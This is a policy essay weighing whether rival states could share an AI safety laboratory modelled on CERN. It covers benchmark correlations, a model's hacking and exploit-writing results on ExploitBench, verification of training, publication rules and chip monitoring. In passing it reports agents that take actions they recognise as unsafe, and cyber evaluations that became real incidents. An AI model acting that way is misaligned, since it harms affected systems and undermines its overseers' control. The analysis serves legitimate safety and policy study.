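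Frazier takes the opposite position in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* and wants international research on AI risks to come first. One argument for this is that inspectors need something to measure. The IAEA can weigh plutonium, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model is too dangerous to release. Brundage thinks outsiders need better ways to verify a system's safety without putting its secrets at risk. A safety laboratory could develop these tests and methods, although an inspectorate could also fund that research itself.

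CERN's convention came into force in 1954, three years before the IAEA began work, but neither needed the other to start, so the history of nuclear physics does not settle whether an AI laboratory or an inspectorate should come first. CERN could operate safely without inspectors because its physics was remote from weapons. The same would not be true of a laboratory that trained frontier models, and MAGIC in particular could not exist without strict enforcement from the beginning.

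The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a way to build an international agency and a CERN for AI together. The agency would monitor computing, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of AI chips. The CERN for AI would train the frontier models in one facility and share them under the agency's supervision. Countries that accepted inspection would be rewarded with access to the models.

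The Soviet Union accepted a similar bargain over the British computers for Serpukhov. China might do the same, but only if the shared models were clearly better than its own.

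## Whether AI safety research can be separated from weapons-relevant capability

Ho and colleagues expected safety research to be easier for countries to share than the most capable models. CERN's physicists could share their work more easily during the Cold War because weapons designers had little use for their results or accelerators. AI safety research is much closer to possible military uses. Safety researchers study models that others want for cyberattacks, run them on the same kinds of computer, and could often take jobs making models more capable.

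Four questions, about results, equipment, people and detection, distinguish particle physics from weapons work. For AI safety, the answers depend on the type of research. For example, a method for checking how a company trained a model is much further from a weapon than a test of whether the model can break into a network.

### Safety scores and capability scores

If models could become safer only by becoming more capable, a laboratory could not share safety improvements without also sharing capability improvements. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the safety benchmarks of the time, which were fixed sets of questions or tasks that produced a score, measured safety separately from capability. The title means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

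They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score.

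Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
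| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Coping with deliberately altered text (AdvGLUE) | 0.66 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

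The general ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the safety benchmarks for ethics, misconceptions and preferred answers mostly measured general ability too. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. How closely it tracks a language model's accuracy can depend heavily on the measure used. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another measure that left accuracy out had a correlation of only 0.20.

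These figures compare different models, so they show which improvements tended to come with greater capability, but not that a particular safety technique made a model more capable, let alone more useful to an army. The weapons figure matters most for decisions about what to share. Models that did better at mathematics and medicine also contained more knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and the results for chemical weapons and hacking were similar.

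All 26 models are now well out of date, but studies from 2026 also find that safety does not simply rise or fall with capability:

- *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks. Those that claimed to measure the same capability ranked models in much the same order. Those that claimed to measure refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often disagreed among themselves. This need not mean that they are badly made, since safety may have many dimensions.
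- *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its composite score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but −0.41 with a separate measure of safety from misaligned behaviour.
- *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that training aimed specifically at safety reduced their vulnerability by substantially more than general progress would predict.

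The last finding is the most encouraging for a shared laboratory, because it suggests that researchers can make models safer without waiting for more capable ones. It doesn't rule out military uses for the techniques.

The word "safe" is also hard to apply, because a model can become more dangerous even as its behavior improves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because GPT-5 can produce harmful output such as weapon designs.

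### One model for attack and defence

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's best-aligned model to date "by essentially all available measures", meaning that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. According to the same document, Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability.

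Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. Developers who train a model to program well may therefore also make it good at hacking.

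Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is limited evidence of how it would perform against well-guarded systems.

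The size of Mythos Preview's advance depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, based mostly on its exploits. It was less sure of an advance in finding flaws, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

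Defenders, like attackers, have a use for a model that can exploit flaws as well as find them. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real.

Safety research can also make a model more useful in a weapon. An army can't rely on a system that ignores orders or invents facts, so a method that corrects these faults removes an obstacle to military use. Testing for dangerous abilities creates another problem, because someone must first work out what a successful attack would look like.

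Together these points make a strong case that AI safety research can't be separated from weapons-relevant capability, but they apply much more to some kinds of safety research than to others. A government could accept all of them and still want to share part of the work.

### What rivals could share most easily

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider what a government might fear from such cooperation. They identify four risks:

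- The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help a rival catch up, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage a model could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

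They then apply these risks to four areas and judge two of them easier for rivals to share. One is research on verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. These methods mostly confirm what someone has already stated, so they seldom make a model more capable. The other is agreement on protocols and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident, where the partners mainly write down what they already know.

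Bucknall and colleagues expect more trouble with shared infrastructure and with evaluations, which are tests of what models can do. A partner could use computers meant for safety research to build something harmful. Evaluations can require secret information about weapons or networks, and often involve techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. One such technique, telling models to "think step by step", greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products.

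Their ranking rests on reasoned judgement rather than measurement, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might be more worried about verification if it meant foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. The authors acknowledge that inspectors could learn about security systems and hardware there. They also note that governments and companies use international standards to advance their own interests, so even protocols are not purely technical.

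They don't rank three areas that make up much of AI safety research: training models to follow intentions, interpretability and robustness. The answers for these, and for testing and verification, look roughly like this:

| Area | Do results help weapons? | Does the equipment have military uses? | Do people carry useful skills? | Could outsiders notice diversion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow intentions | Yes, by making military systems more reliable | Yes, it needs capable models | Yes, they can improve almost any model | Hardly |
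| Robustness | Yes, by making military systems harder to fool | Less so when open models are enough | Yes, they learn how to attack models | Hardly |
| Interpretability | Indirectly | Less so when open models are enough | Yes, they know how models work in detail | Hardly |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Often, if the ability is military | Yes, it needs the most capable models | Yes, some know how to carry out attacks | Hardly, once a rival has the test |
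| Verification | Little | Little, except for work on chips | Some, especially about chip security | Partly, if the method is open to inspection |

Military use is difficult to detect because copying an idea or file removes nothing from the laboratory, whereas CERN's experimenters would have noticed the loss of a large share of their protons. A visitor who learns a training method can use it on a military model back home without anyone in the shared laboratory knowing.

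However, skills already move between the United States and China without a shared laboratory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced a network design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. Keeping Chinese and American safety researchers apart would close only one of many routes by which skills spread, and each side would lose some of the other's ideas.

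### Training and robustness

Training a model to follow people's intentions is the hardest area of safety research to separate from weapons-relevant capability. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Bucknall and colleagues use it as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance, and an army would want both effects.

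Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding refusals, which an army may not want. The same method can teach a model to obey if trainers reward obedience instead. A laboratory could withhold a model that obeys every order, but its published method would still help someone else train one.

Some safety problems are more remote from weapons. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them, so work on flattery addresses a fault that general progress was making worse. Military commanders would also benefit from honest advice, but much less than from a system that reliably carries out a long series of orders.

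Researchers can't avoid the training problem just by giving models better instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. Across several benchmarks, safety instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. The survey also notes early evidence from some benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

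Robustness means that a model keeps working properly when someone tries to trick it. Much robustness research protects the public from criminals who want a chatbot's help, and rival governments can both benefit from that, but it also protects military systems. For example, attackers can make small changes to an image that cause a vision model to misidentify its contents. A defence against this would help a self-driving car read an altered road sign and a missile recognise a disguised target.

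The models needed for robustness work are easier to share, because researchers can test many defences on models that anyone can download. But researchers also have to invent attacks, which are much harder to share than defences against known attacks, because others can use a new attack as soon as they learn about it. If a laboratory finds one that works on both countries' military systems, each government will have a reason to keep it secret.

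### An interpretability method

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings by recording the numbers it computes at each stage between input and answer. If they found a pattern that appears whenever an agent is about to delete files it should keep, they could build an alarm that detects the pattern, or weaken it and see whether the deletions stop. Anthropic used interpretability methods to study several behaviours in Mythos Preview, including destructive actions.

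Nobody can learn how to build a weapon from a pattern in an AI model that predicts when it will delete files. The finding could still help a military indirectly, since armies also want software that doesn't delete their files. Someone who can weaken the pattern behind a destructive action may also be able to weaken a pattern behind a refusal.

A method that explains a model's mistakes could plausibly help its developers fix them and make it more capable, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Ren and colleagues left this area out because it had no well-established benchmarks.

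The method requires access to a model's weights, because a chat window does not show the model's internal numbers. Two rivals could study an open-weight model that both already have, to avoid exchanging secret weights, though that model might lack the dangers of newer ones. A finding about one country's secret model would be much more sensitive, since it might reveal a weakness that the other could exploit.

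The researchers would leave with a detailed understanding of how models work, and AI companies would want to hire them. Particle physicists posed much the same problem as a reserve for weapons work, but here the two jobs are more alike. Even so, interpretability on open models looks like the best candidate for sharing among the three areas that Bucknall and colleagues did not rank.

### A test of hacking ability

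*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The test uses 41 flaws that developers have already repaired in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites.

For each flaw, the test gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and asks for an exploit. A program then checks which of 16 abilities the exploit provides. The abilities are grouped into five tiers. In the top tier, an attacker can run any code inside the V8 process, which is like taking over a browser tab. The program also changes the memory layout between runs, so a model can't succeed just by copying a memory address.

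Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that tier under the standard conditions, although one did twice with its developer's own supporting software.

The features that make ExploitBench a good test would also make it a good training tool. Developers often train a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding success. ExploitBench's automatic score rises with each step towards a working attack, so a developer would not need an expert to judge every attempt. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of dangerous abilities could guide someone who wants to develop those abilities.

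A test can also produce new knowledge about attacks. Seunghyun Lee, a co-creator of ExploitBench, and another expert had once discussed a plan for exploiting one of the flaws and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan without any public description of the technique to draw on. A skilled reader could learn the method from the record of such a test.

The partners may not have to share the model itself. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to the test's creators, who checked them. A rival could check results the same way, but it would have to either trust the developer's account of the run or see much sensitive material.

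The people who design tests of AI hacking ability understand both software flaws and how to exploit them, so exchanging staff would pass on military skills fairly directly. Misuse would also be hard to detect, because a government with a copy of the test could train a hacking model against it in its own data centre.

A badly isolated test can become a real attack. Anthropic found four such incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The company notified the affected parties. It also scanned about 481 million records of its models' work for more cases and found none of similar or greater severity. This hazard is much more immediate than any CERN faced when it lent a detector to Serpukhov.

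Rivals would have to leave out the tests that matter most for preventing cyberattacks, but they could still do useful work together on evaluation. They could test models for bias or false statements, or study how to tell whether a test's answers were in a model's training data. Chinese and American researchers would also have an obvious reason to collaborate on tests in Chinese and English.

### A check on how someone trained a model

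Suppose two governments agree to keep certain biological data out of their models, and one wants to check that the other has complied. The developer could record the training data and save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals. An inspector would then pick a few intervals at random and repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each. If the record is accurate, each rerun should reproduce the next saved copy, apart from small numerical differences.

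The inspector is checking a claim about the model, not trying to discover everything about it, a distinction Bucknall and colleagues consider important. A method for confirming which data or how much computing someone used probably does not help anyone build a better model. There are exceptions. For example, a mathematical proof about a model's behaviour might reveal an ability its developers did not know about.

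Researchers could develop the method with public data and a small model that has no military value. Checks built into AI chips would be more sensitive, because the partners might have to reveal how their hardware works, and because knowing how to protect a chip against tampering also gives an engineer a good idea of how to tamper with one.

A dishonest partner could design the check so that it later passes a model that breaks the agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. This openness would serve some of the same purpose as it did at CERN, because it lets suspicious people inspect the software.

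Applying the method to a real frontier model is the sensitive part, because an inspector who repeats some of the training has to handle the data and weights that the developer wants to protect. The two sides would need a computer that they both trusted and that revealed only whether the model had passed. Other inspections have limited what each side can see. For example, the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors whose resolution they have agreed on in advance.

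The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements while they were rivals, which makes verification the most promising area for a shared laboratory. But verification alone does not make any model safer, because it can only show that a developer followed the rules. Someone still has to know which rules would prevent a disaster.

### Why a government might help a rival anyway

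Supporters of cooperation can reply that a country benefits when its rival's systems are reliable. An AI system that escapes its operators' control could do damage abroad, and criminals could use one country's model to attack the other. A government might reasonably accept a small improvement in its rival's weapons to lower both risks. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two governments already recognise some common interest in reliable control.

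In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues take this precedent from Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of how countries transfer nuclear safety and security technology. They explain that both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

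The case shows that rivals can share a technology even when it is closely tied to weapons. Washington shared the designs of these devices although they were part of the weapons. The devices may also have had some military value to Moscow, since a government can be more confident about deploying weapons that nobody else can set off.

Much AI safety research differs from a lock on a bomb, which prevents unauthorised use but does little to improve authorised use. Training a model to follow intentions more reliably would help a rival carry out a deliberate attack as well as avoid an accidental one. The argument from mutual benefit is therefore stronger for a device that stops a system from acting without permission than for general improvements in reliability.

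The lock was also separate from the explosive, so American officials could describe the lock without describing the explosive. In an AI model, good behaviour and dangerous abilities come from the same set of weights. A closer equivalent to the lock would be a monitor outside the model that checks its actions and can stop them. Bucknall and colleagues think it would be less risky for rivals to cooperate on evaluating such monitors than on evaluating the models directly.

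Simplicity may be the harder condition to meet. A government can pass on a basic idea in a document or a conversation, and the Americans and Soviets did not need a joint laboratory to share the basic designs of the locks. But at Serpukhov, drawings were not enough, and CERN had to send engineers and bring Soviet physicists to Geneva. If an AI safety method works only after months of practice beside a frontier developer's staff, the precedent of the locks gives little reason to expect rivals to share it.

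Cooperation based on a common interest may also not survive bad relations. The United States and China jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain nuclear material, and the methods for protecting it are far better understood than those for controlling AI. If official cooperation can lapse even on nuclear security, a common interest in safe AI is unlikely to sustain it alone.

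## Whether rules on membership, publication and computing power could do the separating

Much AI safety research is so close to military use that a laboratory shared by rivals would have to rely on its own rules about who works there, what it publishes and what its computers run to separate safety research from military work. It would depend on such rules far more than CERN did, and it would be recruiting from a field that has moved towards defence work since 2024.

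### Who now does military work

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" (The Intercept, 2024). The company then removed the general ban on military use. *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) reports a spokesperson's statement that customers still could not use its tools to develop weapons or harm people, but that some national security work fitted its mission. The spokesperson gave the example of a project with DARPA on cybersecurity tools, which a safety laboratory might also want to build.

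Google followed in February 2025, when it revised its AI principles to drop a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who wants a CERN-like body for AI safety, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post called on companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security.

Anthropic ended up in court over two restrictions it kept on the use of its model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth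 formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August a California judge called a parallel designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under a different law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

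Anthropic does military work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its work for the department, and says the company is very proud of that work. Anthropic had also offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable, which would have been safety research, in the ordinary sense of the term, done for the military.

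State institutes have moved in the same direction. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its new remit concentrated on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and left out bias and free speech. It also included work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, which also does defence research.

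American officials often cite China's policy of "civil-military fusion" as a reason to keep Chinese researchers out. Issues in Science and Technology's *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* calls that policy a mirror image of what the United States has done since the 1990s. A rule against every institution with military ties would therefore exclude American as well as Chinese institutions, and with them most of the people who understand frontier models.

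OpenAI and Google were able to drop their restrictions by editing a web page. Universities and national laboratories have "civil clauses", commitments to peaceful research that are often voluntary, and *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes growing pressure on them. In 2024 the directors of DESY, the German accelerator laboratory, opened a discussion on whether to allow military research, and Bavaria passed a law that bans civil clauses at its universities. CERN's exclusion is in a treaty that every member would have to agree to amend. An AI laboratory that wanted its rule to survive a change of government would need to make it similarly hard to amend.

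### CERN's agreement with Mistral

CERN now has to apply its rule to an AI company. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models. CERN's announcement describes a "Large Physics Model" that the partners would train on billions of simulated proton collisions. A chain of specialised programs now turns detector signals into a list of particles. The model would learn the whole chain, and could also flag unexpected signals and help assess designs for future detectors. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) noted that the partners had disclosed no budget or timeline.

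Mistral has a good deal of defence business:

- In February 2025 it began joint development with Helsing, a company whose strike drones Ukraine uses. According to Helsing (2025), the work is on models that help defence platforms understand their surroundings and talk to their operators. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called its models "instrumental in developing a new generation of defence systems".
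- A preliminary agreement with the French armed forces ministry in March 2025 led to a three-year contract that December. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that Mistral will fine-tune models on defence data, meaning that it will train existing models further for military tasks. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) adds joint research on robotics and embedded systems.
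- It is working with Singapore's defence technology agency on AI agents and on drones that navigate by sight, according to Mistral AI's *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents*.
- Its partnership with the aircraft maker covers military aerospace, as Airbus (2026) announced.
- The day before CERN's announcement, La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that France had failed to win EU money for Arcadia, a military command-and-control project that involves Mistral.

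The physics project itself looks compatible with Article II. Its purpose is physics, and a model that reconstructs proton collisions has about as little military use as the collisions themselves. CERN's general principles for AI also require any use of AI at CERN to be non-military. They bind everyone who uses its computing facilities, but they do not cover what Mistral does at its own offices in Paris.

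In practice, however, CERN has been stricter than the text of Article II. It works with institutions that have both civilian and military groups only if they keep the two separate. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, meets this condition because, as Altmann and colleagues note, it keeps its nuclear weapons work in a separate directorate. It is unclear whether Mistral does. CERN's announcement mentions neither the company's defence customers nor any separation between its teams.

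Separating civilian from military work would achieve less at Mistral than at the CEA, where warhead designers and detector builders use different equipment. An AI company can adapt one general model for a bank, a physics laboratory and an army. An engineer who learns at CERN how to train a model on huge amounts of sensor data can also use that skill on a drone's cameras. The gain to Mistral's military work would probably be small, because it already has engineers who are good at this. But CERN has refused partners because of their other work, and it owes its members an explanation of why this case is different.

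### What to publish

Contracts give CERN some control over military use that publication does not. Its licences forbid companies to use its technology for military applications, but CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* notes that "a mere publication of a technology cannot prohibit such use". This hardly matters for accelerator parts, because losing control of a published magnet design carries little risk.

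A licence does little to control how an AI model is used once anyone can download it. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military assistant called ChatBIT that they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it or to take the model back.

A duty to publish everything is riskier in AI than in particle physics, because some results are dangerous no matter who has them. Suppose a laboratory discovers a way to get past the safeguards of most current models, and a training method that makes models resist it. It could handle these two findings in at least three ways.

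If everything is published, outside researchers can check the work, no member gains an advantage, and developers learn about vulnerabilities in their models. But criminals learn about them on the same day, and models that people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable because nobody can recall them.

Under tiered access, the laboratory publishes the defence and gives the attack only to vetted people. Much of the software industry treats newly discovered flaws this way, and it works reasonably well when the vetted people are those who can repair the system. The serious drawback among rival governments is that any member states on the list get a secret attack that non-members lack, which is the private advantage that CERN's founders wanted to rule out. If some members are in a higher tier than others, the laboratory supplies weapons to the top tier.

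The third option is to publish only safety methods and keep the attack inside the laboratory permanently. This boundary is hard to maintain. A detailed account of a defence often reveals the attack, much as a software repair shows where the flaw was. Some safety methods also have military uses. Outsiders could not test the defence without knowing the attack, so they would have to take the laboratory's word that it works.

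Permanent secrecy would also make military work harder to notice, because a laboratory that kept dangerous results secret could hide a military project in the same way.

Delaying publication seems better than any of these for attacks that exploit a fixable flaw. The laboratory would tell the people who maintain the vulnerable system, announce that it was withholding something, and publish once they had repaired the flaw or a deadline had passed. Model weights are different, because nothing gets repaired while the laboratory waits. Still, if openly released models trail the frontier by no more than about a year, withholding a model for much longer than that would add little protection, because the public could already download one with similar capabilities.

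Some results would be dangerous to publish at any time, such as a general method for training models to break into networks. No publication rule handles these well, so a laboratory shared by rivals would do better not to produce them, just as CERN's founders left a nuclear reactor out of their laboratory.

### Chips and data centres

Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than ideas. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the rules aim to keep the chips from Chinese military users and to preserve America's technological lead. They apply outside the United States, as did the controls that troubled British computer makers in 1970. They can cover a chip made abroad if its manufacture depends on American technology. They also restrict the help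 Americans can give advanced Chinese chip factories, because that help can transfer skills.

The rules are weaker than CoCom's in one respect, because CoCom closed in 1994 and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has little power over what its 42 members, including Russia, sell. The United States therefore depends on its allies' cooperation and on threats to foreign firms. Washington has also both tightened and loosened the limits. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. A laboratory with Chinese and American members could not count on any threshold staying in place, so it would probably need its own understanding with Washington before buying any chips.

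Export controls restrict who can get a chip but do little to control what happens to it afterwards. According to ChinaTalk, CoCom often failed to track goods once they had left the factory. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union obtained machine tools from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg, with licence papers that described them as older models or as spare parts for a civilian plant. The tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The suppliers' staff kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984, which weakens the case for any safeguard that relies on the seller to report misuse.

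People have proposed several ways to close this gap. The simplest, which ChinaTalk credits to Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, is a registry of AI chips, so that officials know where exported ones are. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check a random sample. If the owner had moved 5% of the chips elsewhere, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

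A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method fails if someone extracts the key and lets another device answer.

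Other proposals would monitor the computing itself. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, which shows up in power use and network traffic. Chips could also sign the records an inspector needs to rerun parts of the training. A stricter version would give each chip a licence that expires, and the chip would slow down or stop unless a regulator renewed the licence.

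These would have three advantages over the safeguards on the British computers at Serpukhov. They would work between visits, when ICL's inspectors could see nothing. They would make it much harder to pass off one large calculation as another, because rerunning the calculation would expose a false label. And they would depend less on the honesty of the seller's engineers. An expiring licence would also take effect faster than the old limit on spare parts.

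They would also need to be more precise. At Serpukhov, the American experts were willing to let up to about a quarter of the capacity be diverted. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100 of 2022. A quarter of them could reach MAGIC's suggested limit of a trillion trillion operations in about 28 hours, and 1% of them could reach it in a month.

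The bigger problem is that a lot of military work needs very little computing. Training an open model with 70 billion weights on another billion word fragments of military documents would take about 420 billion billion operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight for each fragment. Eight of the same chips would finish in a day and a half. Mistral's contract with the French armed forces involves this kind of adaptation. No plausible monitoring of power use or network traffic would pick out eight chips, and inspecting every program and document on them would reveal so much that few laboratories would accept it.

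Monitoring chips also cannot easily show what a finished model is used for. A model that answers questions about satellite photographs puts much the same load on a chip whether the user is a farmer or an artillery officer.

Each side would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. A government with that fear is unlikely to welcome chips that report their location to a server abroad, and China can refuse them more easily than the Soviet Union could have. It makes its own AI chips, though not the best, and ChinaTalk points out that it can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth minerals. Monitoring therefore looks more practical inside a shared laboratory, where all the members own the machines, than as a condition of selling chips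 to one country.

### A draft Article II for an AI safety laboratory

CERN got by with two sentences. A version for an AI laboratory has to cover more, since the subject matter does less of the work:

1. The Laboratory shall do research on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and limiting the harm they can do. It shall do no work for armed forces, intelligence services or arms makers.
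2. It shall not develop new means of attack. It may test AI systems only against attacks that are already public.
3. Staff and visitors shall do no military work during their stay. An institution that does such work may send only people from groups with no part in it.
4. The Laboratory shall publish all its results. The Council may delay a result that would help someone carry out an attack, for up to one year, and shall announce the delay at once. In the meantime only those who can repair the affected systems may receive it.
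5. The Laboratory's computers shall keep records of their work, which inspectors from any member state may examine.
6. If members go to war with each other, the Laboratory shall start no new projects with institutions in those countries and shall give them no delayed results. Researchers already there may finish their work.

Paragraph 3 would clearly exclude employees of Helsing, a defence company. It is harder to apply to a Mistral engineer who trains general language models and wants to spend a year at the laboratory studying how to detect deception in them. If the armed forces ministry uses a version of the model that her team trained, her team arguably has a part in military work, and on that reading hardly any frontier developer could send its best people. It would be more realistic to exclude only groups that work specifically for a military customer. The engineer could then come, and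 take home whatever she had learned. Paragraph 3 would therefore keep weapons projects out of the laboratory but do almost nothing to stop skills learned there from being used in military work.

The draft has a real defect in how it treats cyber evaluations. Suppose someone proposes to test a frontier model's hacking ability on flaws that developers have already repaired. Paragraph 2 seems to allow this, since the flaws are public, but such a test can still produce a new means of attack, as ExploitBench did. The second sentence would have to limit these tests to models that anyone can already download, so that the laboratory did nothing outsiders could not already do. That limit would be a serious drawback, because national institutes would have to keep testing the newest models separately.

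A member state's army could use the laboratory's published results without breaching the draft. CERN's convention has the same gap, for the same reason. A peace clause like JINR's could be added, but ChatBIT suggests that an army would ignore it. The only protection is to choose research that is less useful to armies, for example by favouring verification over training models to follow intentions. The Council would have to judge each project's military usefulness before it started, which paragraph 1 should require but does not.

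CERN's founders left later Councils to decide what to do about a war between members. In 2022 its members had to improvise, and they cut off Russian universities but kept ties with JINR. Paragraph 6 sets the rule in advance and applies it to every belligerent, so nobody has to vote on who started the war. A great power might sign that, though it would hardly sign a clause that let its rivals expel it. But the rule would treat an invaded country the same as its invader. If it had applied to Russia and Ukraine, institutes in both countries would have lost new projects, and it is hard to imagine most European governments accepting that.

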